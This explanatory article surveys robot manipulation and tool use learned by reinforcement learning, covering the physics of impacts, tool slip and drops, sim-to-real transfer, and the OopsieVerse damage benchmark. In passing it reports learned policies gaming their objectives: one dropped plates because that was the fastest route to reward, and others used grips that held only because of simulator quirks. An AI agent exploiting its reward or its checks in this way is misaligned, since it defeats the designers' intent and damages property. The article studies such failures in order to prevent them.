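# Robots that learn to use tools by reinforcement learning: how they damage things and how the damage is prevented

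## How a robot learns to handle objects, and what counts as harm

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. In robotics, the agent controls a machine with motors, and the reward is a number that goes up when the machine does what its designers wanted, such as putting a plate on a shelf. Most of what people would want from a robot in a kitchen or workshop is manipulation, which means moving and rearranging objects, including tools. A robot can complete a manipulation task and still do damage. For example, an arm can knock over a glass while putting the plate on the shelf. If the reward depends only on where the plate ends up, it is the same whether or not the glass falls.

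In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm pouring water into a cup next to a laptop, then ran the task on a Franka Panda, an arm common in research laboratories. They counted a pour as a success once at least 10 ml had reached the cup. They recorded water on the laptop separately, as unsafe behaviour, so a trial could count as a success even if the laptop got wet.

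### One action, from camera to contact

The loop begins with the sensors. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot at the robotics company Physical Intelligence with two arms, a camera between them, another on each wrist, and sensors that read the position of every joint and gripper. The pouring policy of Balaji and colleagues took the arm's joint readings and the objects' poses (positions and orientations) as inputs, and used no images.

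A policy is the learned rule that turns such readings into the next action. It rarely drives the motors directly. In the pouring experiment, the policy output six numbers, three to slightly change the position of the end effector (the gripper, hand or tool at the end of the arm) and three to slightly rotate it, along with a command to open or close the gripper. Amin and colleagues' robots instead receive target joint angles 50 times a second. A conventional controller then works out what the motors must do to reach the target.

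Researchers control only part of this lower layer. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), it generally runs on dedicated hardware and firmware to which the vendor restricts access, often with hidden filters and protective limits on how fast a command may change. Motors also respond late, gears have play in them, and the power electronics add a further delay of some hundreds of microseconds. As a result, the arm's movement never quite matches the command.

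Then the gripper touches the cup, or water leaves the container, and physics determines what happens next. The sensors register the result and the loop starts again. During training, the robot also receives a reward.

Large policies also add a delay. They are slow to compute, so they output a chunk of many actions at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a widely used scheme in which the computer works out the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. Until the next chunk is ready, the arm moves based on old images, so a robot pouring water into a cup will keep pouring even if the cup tips.

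### The loop as a Markov decision process

Researchers write this loop down as a Markov decision process. In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, it has five parts, (S, A, P, r, γ):

- S is the set of states. For the pour, a state holds the angles and speeds of the joints, the poses of container, cup and laptop, and how much water is where.
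- A is the set of actions, here the small changes of pose and the gripper command.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the robot takes action a in state s. On a physical robot nobody writes P down; physics supplies it.
- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened before. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

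J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. At 50 actions a second, 100 steps take two seconds.

A real robot never observes the full state. Its observations are noisy and incomplete. For example, the arm may block the camera's view of the laptop, and no camera shows how slippery the container is. This makes the process *partially observable*. In the textbook treatment that Aljalbout and colleagues give, the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it from past actions and observations. In practice, most systems instead use a compact set of features that a network extracts from the raw sensor data. A robot can therefore spill on a laptop either because its policy is bad or because its inputs did not reveal the laptop's position.

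The reward is often very simple. Amin and colleagues use one that fits almost any task: −1 for every step, 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded, and a large negative number at the last step if it failed. A pour that succeeds after 200 steps gets a total of −200, and one that takes 300 steps gets −300. This reward reflects harm only if harm affects whether an attempt is labelled a success. In their espresso task, dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee counted as failure, so the reward covered some kinds of harm. But if a pour counted as a success whenever 10 ml reached the cup, a quick pour that splashed would earn a higher reward than a slow one that didn't. Kushwaha and colleagues survey the alternative of recording harm as a cost, a separate number with its own limit.

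### Why most of the practice happens in simulation

A robot learning by trial and error needs many attempts, and some of them break things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) calls exploration on a physical robot "prohibitively time-consuming and unsafe" for manipulation, because the range of possible observations and actions is so large. Someone also has to reset the scene after each attempt, such as by refilling a container or drying the table. A simulator resets instantly and can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. After training in simulation, developers copy the policy to a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

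Training in a simulator puts no real objects at risk, but it can hide damaging behaviour. Balaji and colleagues observe that most simulators do not model damage. A simulated laptop keeps working however much water is spilled on it, unless somebody has programmed it to fail, so a policy can repeat a damaging action a million times without the results showing it.

Simulators also get contact wrong. To run fast, they treat touching surfaces as a few points or as springs with dampers, and they simplify friction, whereas real materials deform, stick, slip and let go. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting these inaccuracies, and that running it on hardware can then endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies masses, lighting, delays and sensor noise between simulation runs. The policy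 has to work across all these variations, and may then work in the real world too. The simulator can be imperfect as long as the policy performs about as well on the robot as it did in simulation. But Aljalbout and colleagues acknowledge in the same survey that two policies with the same success rate can differ in how badly they fail.

By 2024, reinforcement learning had worked best where developers could list the tasks and objects in advance, as in grasping, assembly and turning an object within the hand. Tang and colleagues judged that it was less mature for manipulation than for walking, and that it had rarely been used for manipulation outside the laboratory.

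### Copying people, and improving on the copy

Many of today's manipulation policies are trained by imitation learning, which uses no reward. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and a network learns to copy the recorded actions. Small errors then accumulate as the robot drifts away from the situations in the recordings. The policy also copies its demonstrators' carelessness, and it can at best perform as well as they do.

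In the experiment with the laptop, Balaji and colleagues trained two policies in simulation by imitation, without RL, to pour and to shelve a cereal box among fragile objects. The first policy learned from operators who had no display of the damage they were causing. The second learned from a larger pool of demonstrations, after the researchers had removed every episode in which an object's damage score passed a limit. Each policy then had 20 trials on the Franka arm, spread over the two tasks. The first completed the task in 70% of trials, but did so without visible damage in only 5% of trials. The second completed it in 75%, and without visible damage in 65%. The second policy therefore caused far less visible damage, with about the same task success. However, the trials were few and the experimenters judged damage by eye. They also pooled the results of the two tasks, so there is no separate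 figure for the laptop.

Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a policy depart from the demonstrations, so it can find a faster way to pour than any operator showed it, or a more reckless one. RL used to start from an untrained policy, but increasingly it starts from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction such as "make me an espresso" and outputs robot actions. The VLA of Amin and colleagues combines a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters with a further 860 million parameters that produce the movements. It was first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

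To improve the vision-language-action model (VLA) on a particular task, the researchers had robots attempt it. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake. A second network learned to predict, from the images, how many steps remained until success. The researchers marked an action as positive if it led to an outcome that was better than predicted by more than a set margin, and they marked all human corrections as positive. They then trained the VLA on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the VLA runs on the robot, this input is set to positive.

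This method more than doubled successes per hour on folding varied laundry and making espresso, and cut failures by about half. In a stricter test, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, the success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts, without any human corrections. People still have to label attempts and reset the scene. The two measures, success rate and successes per hour, do not include damage that the human raters did not count as failure.

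Later systems need far less practice. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 successes in 30 attempts on every task tried, including plugging in a string of lights and striking a pool ball into a pocket, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. Thirty successes in 30 attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. *RL Token* (2026) reports that robots became faster and more successful within a few hours at driving screws, fastening zip ties, and inserting Ethernet and charger plugs. The reason it gives for learning quickly is that every failure on a real robot takes effort and causes wear. All of these systems learn on hardware, where a bad attempt can break something.

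### The harms

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, count as safety failures not only injury and breakage but also broken constraints and states from which the task cannot recover. Sorted by what suffers, with the pour as the case:

- Collision on the way to the task. The arm reaches for the container and its elbow hits a shelf.
- Damage to the object handled. The gripper crushes the cup it is meant to steady. A paper cup stands a drop better than a squeeze, so the kind of force matters as well as its size.
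- Damage to the tool or the robot. This can be sudden, since exceeding a motor's torque limit even once may ruin it, or slow, as wear loosens the joints and the arm stops behaving as it did in training.
- Damage to bystander objects, which have no part in the task. The laptop belongs here. The harm need not come from force: water and heat do it too.
- Injury to people, from a hard first impact, from steady pressure, or from whatever the robot is holding.
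- Changes that nobody can undo. Spilled water does not go back into the container.

The last item can apply to any of the others. Knocking over an empty cup and soaking a keyboard are both accidents with bystander objects, but the robot can undo only the first, by standing the cup up again.

### Why touching is harder than avoiding

A robot that only has to cross a room can simply keep a minimum distance from everything around it. A manipulator cannot follow that rule because it has to touch things to do its work, and this contact can cause damage.

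*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of guaranteeing safety to the physics of contact. When a tool hits a surface, or stops sticking and starts to slide, the equations that govern its motion change abruptly, and a proof of safety that held before may no longer hold. Reaching a target position can also conflict with limiting force. Suppose a controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, and the policy sets a target one centimetre below a hard table top. The arm cannot reach the target, so it presses on the table with 20 newtons. The target position alone gives no sign of danger, and a stiffer arm would press harder. Force limits also depend on the kind of contact and on speeds and accelerations as well as positions, so a safety check is hard to design and harder to prove correct.

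By this definition, a contact-rich task needs sustained contact that changes as the work goes on, as in grinding, cutting or pushing a peg into a hole. Pouring barely qualifies, because the grip on the container stays fixed and, if all goes well, the container touches nothing else. The danger comes from the water, and limiting the robot's force would not keep it from spilling.

### Where a safeguard can go

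Kim and colleagues group safeguards by whether they act while the system plans the task, while the policy produces an action, or while the robot carries it out. For the pour, the system might plan to move the laptop first or approach the cup from the far side. Training can reduce the reward when water spills or exclude careless demonstrations. A safety filter between the policy and the controller can check each target and block any that would tilt the container over the keyboard. The controller can cap the force and let the arm give way when something pushes back, and a sensor monitor can stop the pour when water appears where it should not. Their survey, which covers work up to April 2026, finds limited evidence for safeguards at the policy stage and weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact.

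Zhang and colleagues make a different distinction, between safety while the robot is still exploring and safety once it is at work. A filter can be used in both periods, but a penalty in the reward only shapes what the policy eventually learns, so it can't stop a harmful action on the first attempt.

Safeguards also change how a robot responds to its policy's commands. Laboratories commonly set software limits, called virtual walls, that a physical robot's arm may not cross, but leave them out of the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues list this among the causes of failed transfer from simulation to the real robot, because the policy was trained without the walls and may not react sensibly to them. They recommend running the same software, including the safety checks, in simulation and on the robot.

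## What a tool changes: reach, speed, force and grip

An arm can keep its own links clear of a shelf and still hit the shelf with what it is holding. A tool extends the robot with a rigid part that has no motor, usually has no sensors, and stays in place only because the fingers grip it. A virtual wall that stops the hand short of the shelf will not stop a 30 cm hammer unless the robot's collision model includes the hammer.

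### A longer lever

When a joint turns, a point at distance r from its axis moves at speed v = ωr, where ω is the rate of turning in radians per second. A wrist turning at 2 rad/s moves a fingertip 0.1 m away at 0.2 m/s, and a tool tip 0.4 m away at 0.8 m/s. A speed limit on the hand therefore does not limit the speed of the tool tip. If the robot takes a tenth of a second to detect a problem and start braking, the fingertip travels 2 cm in that time and the tool tip 8 cm.

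An error in a tool's angle likewise shifts the tip in proportion to the tool's length. If a 0.3 m tool sits 3 degrees (0.052 radians) off its intended angle, its tip is off by 0.3 × 0.052 m, or about 16 mm. That is enough for a hammer to miss a nail and dent the board, even if the hand is exactly in the position the policy commanded.

A longer tool also increases the twist that a force at the tip puts on the wrist. A force of 20 newtons produces a twist of 8 newton-metres when the tip is 0.4 m from the wrist, but only 2 newton-metres when it is 0.1 m away. The motor and the grip both have to resist that twist.

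A tool can also concentrate force on a small area. A force of 20 newtons spread over a flat pad of 1 cm² produces a pressure of 0.2 megapascals. The same force applied through a blade edge 0.1 mm wide, touching along 20 mm, produces 10 megapascals, fifty times as much. A force limit that suits a fingertip may therefore be far too high for a knife, especially near people.

### How hard a moving tool hits

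The simplest model of an impact is a single mass m running into a spring of stiffness k at speed v. The mass is the robot's *effective mass*, meaning how heavy the robot is at the point of contact, in the direction of the blow. The spring stands for whatever gives way, such as the tool, the object or some padding. When the spring reaches its greatest compression x, the mass has stopped and all its energy of motion is in the spring:

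½mv² = ½kx²

This gives x = v√(m/k). The force in a spring is kx, so the peak force is

F = v√(mk)

An effective mass of 4 kg moving at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of about 224 newtons at a contact stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, and about 71 newtons at 5,000 newtons per metre. Making the contact ten times softer cuts the peak force by a factor of about three because the mass stops over 14 mm instead of 4.5 mm. At either stiffness, halving the speed also halves the peak force.

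The robot also has little time to react. In the model, the force peaks after (π/2)√(m/k) seconds, which is 14 milliseconds for the stiff contact and 44 for the soft one. A policy that sends 50 commands a second leaves 20 milliseconds between them, so the stiff impact can peak before the next command arrives. The robot has to limit the force in advance, by moving slowly or having something soft at the point of contact.

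Engineers use the same formula to set speed limits. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives it as v ≤ F_max/√(km), quoting TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. This version assumes that the struck object cannot move away. If it can, the reduced mass 1/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂) replaces m. A free-standing half-kilogram cup would receive about 75 newtons from the stiff impact, instead of the full 224 it would receive if backed against a wall.

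Under TS 15066, effective mass can be roughly estimated as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole payload, including any tool. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, and *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) uses this to explain why two commercial arms hit harder in some positions than in others. Effective mass also depends on the grip. In *Safe Robotic Grasping* (2017), a robot struck a force sensor with an object it had picked up, and grips with a larger computed effective mass produced higher peak forces.

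If only the wrist turns, a weightless extension would make the tip faster without raising the peak force. The effective mass at distance r from the wrist is m = I/r², where I is the moment of inertia, a measure of how hard the turning parts are to spin up or stop. The tip's speed is v = ωr, so the formula F = v√(mk) becomes F = ω√(Ik), which doesn't depend on r. A hammer hits hard because it puts mass far from the wrist, which increases I. If the hand has a moment of inertia of 0.02 kg·m², a half-kilogram hammer head 0.4 m away adds another 0.08 and raises the peak force by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

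The mass-and-spring model leaves out several things:

- **The motors keep pushing.** *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) gives a fuller formula that includes the motors' force and the robot's own stiffness. Without that stiffness, and with a steady push P, it reduces to F = P + √(P² + v²mk). A push of 50 newtons raises the stiff peak from 224 to 279 newtons and the soft peak from 71 to 137. Softness therefore helps less if the arm keeps driving forward.
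- **A robot is not one lump.** *Bounded Collision Force by the Sobolev Norm* (2018) models the motor and the link as separate masses, with flexibility at the joint and at the end effector. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) separates a finger from the heavier robot behind it, and includes a controller that pulls the robot back once it detects the collision.
- **Materials do not behave like ideal springs.** They absorb energy, dent and break. A glass that shatters at 100 newtons never experiences 224. The formula also gives no information about pressure, so it treats a flat pad and a blade alike.

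### Slipping and dropping

A tool can also turn or slide in the robot's hand, and then the robot's estimate of where the tip is becomes wrong.

Gupta, Mirzaee and Yuan (2026), in *Grasp to Act*, measured this movement while a robot hand with 16 joints hammered, sawed, cut, stirred and scooped. Their method first tries many grips in simulation, pulling and twisting the tool in 12 directions with growing force, and favours the grips that hold longest. A policy trained by RL then corrects the finger joints during the task, while the wrist replays a path taken from a human demonstration. The policy never observes the tool directly, so it has to infer a slip from changes in the finger joints' angles and torques.

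In simulation, a robot using a 30 cm hammer weighing 520 g had an average error of 7.3 degrees in the tool's angle when it kept its selected grip without corrections. With corrections, the error fell to 1.4 degrees. If the hammer head were 30 cm from the hand, these errors would shift it by about 38 mm and 7 mm. The actual shifts are smaller because the hand holds the handle some way from its end.

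The researchers also trained a policy by RL alone, without the selected grips. It never dropped the training hammer in simulation, but it kept hold of a second hammer, which it had not trained on, in only 46.6% of episodes. The full method kept hold of all three hammers every time. The RL-only policy also did badly on the physical robot, where the hammer and saw slipped under large forces. In simulation it had found grips that used few fingers and looked unstable but held under the simulator's physics.

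A dropped tool is also a hazard, and no controller can slow it down once it has left the hand. A 331 g mallet that falls 30 cm lands at 2.4 m/s. By the impact formula, it hits a surface of stiffness 50,000 newtons per metre with a force of about 310 newtons, more than the 4 kg arm exerted at 0.5 m/s.

The tool can also drop what it carries, and its shape affects how easily that happens. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Aware Tool Selection and Manipulation Planning with Learned Energy-Informed Guidance*, tested this with a non-RL planner that scores each tool by the least energy an object would need to escape from it. In disturbance tests, scissors typically fell from a coat hook at around 18 newtons and from a slatwall hook at 30, but stayed on a three-pronged treble hook up to 40. A robot that can choose its tool can prevent some drops before it moves.

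### SimToolReal: one policy for many tools

A robot would be of little use in a home if it needed separate training for every hammer and brush. *SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, February 2026) trained a single policy to handle tools it had not been trained on. The robot has 29 joints, 7 in a KUKA arm and 22 in a five-fingered hand.

The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation, on random tool-like objects. Each object had a handle 5 to 30 cm long and a head attached at a right angle, both made from simple boxes or rounded cylinders. The head was often denser than the handle, as in a real hammer. The policy had to pick the object up from a table and bring it to a random goal pose, then to another one nearby, and so on. This was the only task, and the simulator contained no nails to hit or dirt to sweep.

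The reward had three parts: a penalty for fast joint movements, a reward for grasping and lifting the object, and a reward for getting closer to the goal pose, with a large bonus for reaching it. The speed penalty was partly meant to reduce wear on the robot, but the reward had no term for wear on the tool. An attempt ended if the robot dropped the object or if the force on the table exceeded 100 newtons, so a policy that slammed into the table lost the chance to earn further bonuses. The simulator also pushed and twisted the object at random to encourage firm grips.

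A person sets a real task by performing it once in front of a depth camera. Software reconstructs the tool's shape and turns its movement into a series of goal poses. The policy receives the robot's joint readings, the tool's current pose, the next goal pose, and a box marking where to hold the tool. When the tool comes close enough to one goal pose, the system moves to the next.

The team ran 24 tasks five times each, making 120 real runs with 12 tools. They scored each run by *task progress*, the share of goal poses that the tool reached. The average over all tasks works out at 79%, and 70 of the 120 runs reached every pose. Both erasers scored 100% in every run. The worst task, spinning a short screwdriver upright, averaged 38%. The best hammering result came from a claw hammer that the team had 3D-printed. It weighed 36 g, much less than an ordinary hammer, and averaged 100% when swung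 downwards, against 84% for a 331 g rubber mallet.

The failures divide as follows:

| Cause | Share of failures | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the tool's pose | 43.7% | Small, symmetrical or poorly visible tools |
| Dropped the tool | 34.5% | Heavy tools, while turning them or touching something |
| Did not finish turning the tool in the hand | 18.2% | Thin tools |
| Failed to grasp the tool | 3.6% | Markers, which often rolled off the table |

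Lost tracking is a sensing fault, but it leaves the robot holding a tool without knowing where the tool is pointing. Drops were the most common physical failure and happened in roughly one run in seven. The policy usually tried to pick up a dropped tool if it was still within reach. This helps the robot finish the task, but it doesn't protect whatever the tool hit when it fell.

Turning a tool within the hand risks dropping it, but turning it with the arm can cause collisions. The team compared their policy on a brush-sweeping task with a method that fixes the grip after lifting the tool and does all further turning with the arm. The fixed grip worked when the brush already pointed the right way. When the brush needed a 90-degree turn, the arm hit the table because the planner could not find a path that turned the brush as required and kept the arm clear. A simpler planner followed the goal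 poses more closely but collided severely with the table. Turning the tool in the fingers can prevent such collisions because the arm does not have to swing around it.

The policy has no general way to avoid obstacles. Kedia and colleagues call conditioning on goal poses alone "environment-blind" and warn that it can cause collisions in cluttered scenes. The policy receives no information about a glass beside the brush, and its training scenes had no glass to avoid. A person's demonstration may guide the brush safely past the glass, but the robot's forearm is shaped differently from a person's and may still knock the glass over.

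### Following the path is not finishing the job

Task progress measures whether the tool followed its path, not whether the nail went in or anything broke. Kedia and colleagues say that following the path does not guarantee a completed task, especially when the task needs large forces. A run can also reach 100% after several retries, because each goal pose stays the target until the tool reaches it.

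The measure is also imprecise at the tool's tip. A pose counted as reached when four reference points around the handle were all within 2 cm of their targets. The outermost points lie only about 7 cm from the middle of the handle, so a tool tilted 16 degrees about that point would still pass, even though a hammer head 20 cm away from it would be more than 5 cm off target.

In *DAPPT*, Han and Deng (2026) trained a policy by RL to move tools along set paths, then ran it 20 times on each of six real tasks. They scored the movement and the result separately. When scooping sand, the robot gripped and moved the scoop correctly in all 20 runs, but picked up more than 4 g of sand in only 14. When rolling dough, it moved the rolling rod correctly in 16 runs and rolled far enough in 11.

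Han and Deng also tested the SimToolReal policy in a simulator that included sand. It left 95% of the sand unscraped, while their own policy left 17% at its best setting. The comparison is limited because a language model wrote the paths for the SimToolReal policy, and Han and Deng had tuned their own policy's settings for the result. Still, it shows that a policy trained only to reach poses can fail when the work depends on how the tool presses on something.

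Pressing harder may finish the work but can also cause damage. In the real scraping task, setting the scraper's target height lower closed the gap under the blade and left a cleaner table. A target below the surface makes the blade press on the table, as with the spring-like controller described earlier. Han and Deng used a low-stiffness controller, which limits that force, but they did not report scratches or contact forces.

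### What a better grip changed

*EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, October 2026) changed how the policy explores during training. RL normally tries new actions by adding random noise to each joint separately, which rarely produces a coordinated grip in a hand with 22 joints. The researchers converted recordings of human hand movements to the robot's hand and found the main patterns in which the joints move together. Nine patterns captured 90% of the variation. During training, they added noise along these patterns as well as to the separate joints. The policy could still move every joint independently, and they switched off the added noise when it ran on the robot.

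They trained one policy with the new noise and one with ordinary noise on the SimToolReal task, then tested both on the physical robot. Across hammering, wiping, scooping and brushing, average task progress was 82% with the new noise and 33% with ordinary noise. The policy trained with ordinary noise typically pinched the tool between the pad of the middle finger and the backs of the two fingers beside it. The backs of the fingers have little friction, so the tool tended to slip, and the robot often had to drop it and grasp it again to turn it. The policy trained with the new noise held the tool with the pads of the thumb, index and middle fingers, supported by the ring finger. This grip was more stable and let the robot turn the tool in its hand.

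The jump from 33% to 82% is measured against a baseline that the researchers retrained with half of the original training budget, rather than against the original SimToolReal policy, which averaged 79% on its own, larger set of tasks. Each method's result rests on a single long training run. The researchers also let the fingers use their full sideways range, which Kedia and colleagues had narrowed to keep the fingers from colliding and damaging the hand. *EigenDEXplore* gives no count of drops, finger collisions or damaged objects, so the evidence that its grip is safer comes from the researchers' description of how the tools moved in the hand.

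## Measuring damage and safe task completion

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot broke a glass while completing its task, so comparing policies for safety requires a second measure. The most direct is the *safe completion rate*, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task without causing damage beyond a stated limit. The main difficulty is defining damage using quantities that a simulator or sensor can provide.

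Balaji and colleagues, who ran the pouring experiment with the laptop, built OopsieVerse to measure damage. It combines DamageSim, a plug-in that computes damage inside an existing simulator, with OopsieBench, a set of 21 household tasks. Some of the tasks exist in two simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, which makes 32 versions in all. Most tasks can be completed either by a shortcut that risks breaking something or by a gentler method.

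### A health score for every part

DamageSim gives each rigid part of an object a health score that starts at 100 and can fall to 0. A cabinet's door and frame have separate scores, and the cabinet as a whole is only as healthy as its worst part. The robot has scores too. At every step of the physics simulation, the plug-in subtracts whatever damage force, heat and liquid have done:

h(t) = h(t − 1) − (d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)

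The mechanical term, d_mech, treats a blow and a squeeze differently. The simulator supplies every contact force on a part, along with the direction in which the part is accelerating. The plug-in splits each force into a component along that direction and a component at right angles to it, then adds up the sizes of each:

F∥ = |f∥,1| + |f∥,2| + …

F⊥ = |f⊥,1| + |f⊥,2| + …

When an arm knocks a cup sideways, the cup accelerates in the direction of the blow, so most of the force goes into F∥. F⊥ represents sustained loads that produce little movement, such as crushing. The plug-in adds the magnitudes of the forces, so two fingers that each press with 20 newtons from opposite sides count as 40 newtons instead of cancelling out. F⊥ should capture this kind of load, but the split is less reliable when the robot squeezes an object without moving it, because the object has no clear direction of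 acceleration.

Two weights, α and β, then combine the sums into a single load ε. Damage begins when the load passes a threshold E, and a scale Λ sets how many points each further newton costs:

ε = αF∥ + βF⊥

d_mech = Λ · max(ε − E, 0)

Suppose a cup has α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 20 newtons and a scale of 0.5 points per newton. A contact with F∥ = 25 N and F⊥ = 20 N gives a load of 25 + 10 = 35 newtons. The load is 15 newtons over the threshold, so the cup loses 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points in one step and drops from 100 to 92.5. In most of their tests, Balaji and colleagues call an attempt safe only if every tracked object stays above 95, so this one step makes the attempt unsafe. If the same load continued, the cup would reach zero on the fourteenth step.

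Damage from heat and liquid is calculated in the same way. An object loses health in proportion to how far its temperature is above a hot threshold or below a cold one. The robot's hot threshold is 40 degrees, and it loses 1 point per step for each degree above that, so at 46 degrees it loses 6 points per step. The simulator represents water as particles, and the plug-in counts how many touch each part. The laptop takes no damage from the first 20 particles, then loses 5 points per step for each additional one, so 22 particles would reduce its health to zero in ten steps. Only OmniGibson tracks temperature and liquids, so in RoboCasa the score covers only mechanical damage.

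Balaji and colleagues set very different mechanical damage values for different objects. The last column below, calculated from the formula, gives the load above the threshold that removes 5 points in a single step.

| Object | α | β | Threshold | Points per newton | Excess that costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 N | 100 | 0.05 N |
| Laptop | 1 | 0.5 | 80 N | 100 | 0.05 N |
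| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 N | 10 | 0.5 N |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 N | 1 | 5 N |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 N | 0.2 | 25 N |
| Default | 1 | 1 | 30 N | 0.1 | 50 N |

A wineglass loses all 100 health points when the force on it exceeds its limit by one newton, so it is scored as either intact or broken. The score shows gradual wear only for sturdier objects. Because the robot's α is 0.01, a blow of 1,000 newtons along its direction of acceleration counts as 10 newtons and doesn't reduce its health. Under these settings, a robot damages itself mainly by pressing on things and hardly at all by crashing into them.

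### What robots damaged while succeeding

Balaji and colleagues trained imitation policies on five tasks: shelving a cereal box, pouring water, adding wood to a lit fireplace, wiping a countertop and picking up an egg. Human operators recorded the demonstrations by steering a simulated robot. For half of the demonstrations, the operators saw a live health bar for each object, and damaged objects could turn red on the screen. The bars also showed damage outside the camera's view, such as when a wine bottle fell behind the furniture.

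A wiping policy trained on all the demonstrations completed the task on every attempt, but only 35% of the attempts were safe. The researchers expected the robot to damage itself by pressing on the counter, which a person watching the counter get clean would have little reason to suspect.

The researchers then tried two ways of removing harmful data. The first dropped every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95. The second dropped only the moments that led to damage within eight steps, which kept more data but missed harm that took longer to appear. Both methods raised safe completion substantially across the five tasks, as did training only on demonstrations recorded with health bars.

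On the shelf, the policy trained on whole filtered demonstrations more often moved the cereal box away from the fragile items and towards a paper bag of flour, even though it then had to push against the bag. The safer policy therefore still made contact, but with an object that could withstand it. In the damage model, the bag starts to lose health only at about 1,500 newtons.

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA that learned by imitation. They used it as released, without further training on the tasks, and applied a stricter criterion. An attempt counted as safe only if the plug-in recorded no damage at all. These are seven of the eight tasks:

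| Task | Completed | Completed undamaged | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Pick up scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Move object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Attach camera | 8% | 4% | 71 |

The microwave door's average health was 34 out of 100, which means heavy damage, at least by the model's standards. A low safe completion rate alone would not show this, because the criterion is so strict that even a trivial scuff from a load barely above the threshold makes an attempt count as unsafe.

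Comparing the completion rate with the safe completion rate misses damage done in failed attempts. In the counter-to-microwave task, a fifth of attempts succeeded, all without damage, so the two rates were equal. But average health across all attempts was only 29 out of 100. The successful attempts, at full health, contributed 20 of those points, so the failed attempts must have averaged about 12. A separate rate of unsafe attempts is useful because it includes failed attempts that caused damage.

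The figures for GR00T contain two inconsistencies. The stated number of attempts per task is 30, but all the percentages are multiples of four, which fits 25. The eighth task, turning on a stove, has 88% completion, 8% safe completion and a printed average health of 0.2192, which cannot be on the 100-point scale because the undamaged attempts alone would bring the average to 8. Neither inconsistency could explain a gap as wide as 92% against 4%.

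A low safe completion rate can also just mean that a policy is bad at the task. π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, completed an average of 17.5% of attempts on the four RoboCasa tasks, none of them safely. GR00T completed 73% of attempts and safely completed 18%.

### Putting the score into the reward

A damage score that changes at every step can also serve as a training signal. For RL, Balaji and colleagues subtracted it from the task reward:

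r = R_task − w(d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)

Here w sets how heavily damage counts, and choosing its value is a separate problem. The researchers tried this reward in three simulated tasks, applying RL differently in each.

In the plate-placing task, the robot starts with a plate in its gripper and has to put it on a target area of the counter. The policy trained from scratch for 100,000 steps. Its task reward was the negative distance to the target, plus a large bonus for success. With this reward alone, the policy learned to drop the plate, because that was the fastest way to get it down, and almost none of its attempts were safe. With the damage penalty added at w = 2, it learned to set the plate down gently, and over 80% of its attempts were safe.

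The policy for moving a cup of water first learned by imitation from 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe. It completed the task every time, but only 20% of its attempts were safe. After 30,000 steps of RL with the damage penalty, all of its attempts were safe. The task was fairly simple because the policy received the exact poses of the gripper and the cup, kept the gripper closed, and chose only the direction and distance of each small movement.

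In the cereal-box shelving task, the robot started with an imitation policy that turns random noise into a chunk of eight actions. RL left that policy unchanged and trained a second network to choose the noise, so it could only select among movements the policy could already produce. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%, while task completion stayed about the same. The gain may be smaller here because this method can change so little.

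Of the three tasks, only the plate task compares RL with the penalty to RL without it, so it gives the clearest evidence that the penalty caused the improvement. The other two compare a policy after RL with the imitation policy it started from, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra practice, although a task reward that ignores spills does little to train a policy not to spill.

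The shelf result is also statistically uncertain. If the researchers ran 30 attempts per policy, which would fit the percentages and match what they did for imitation learning, safe completions rose from 4 to 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

### What other benchmarks count as harm

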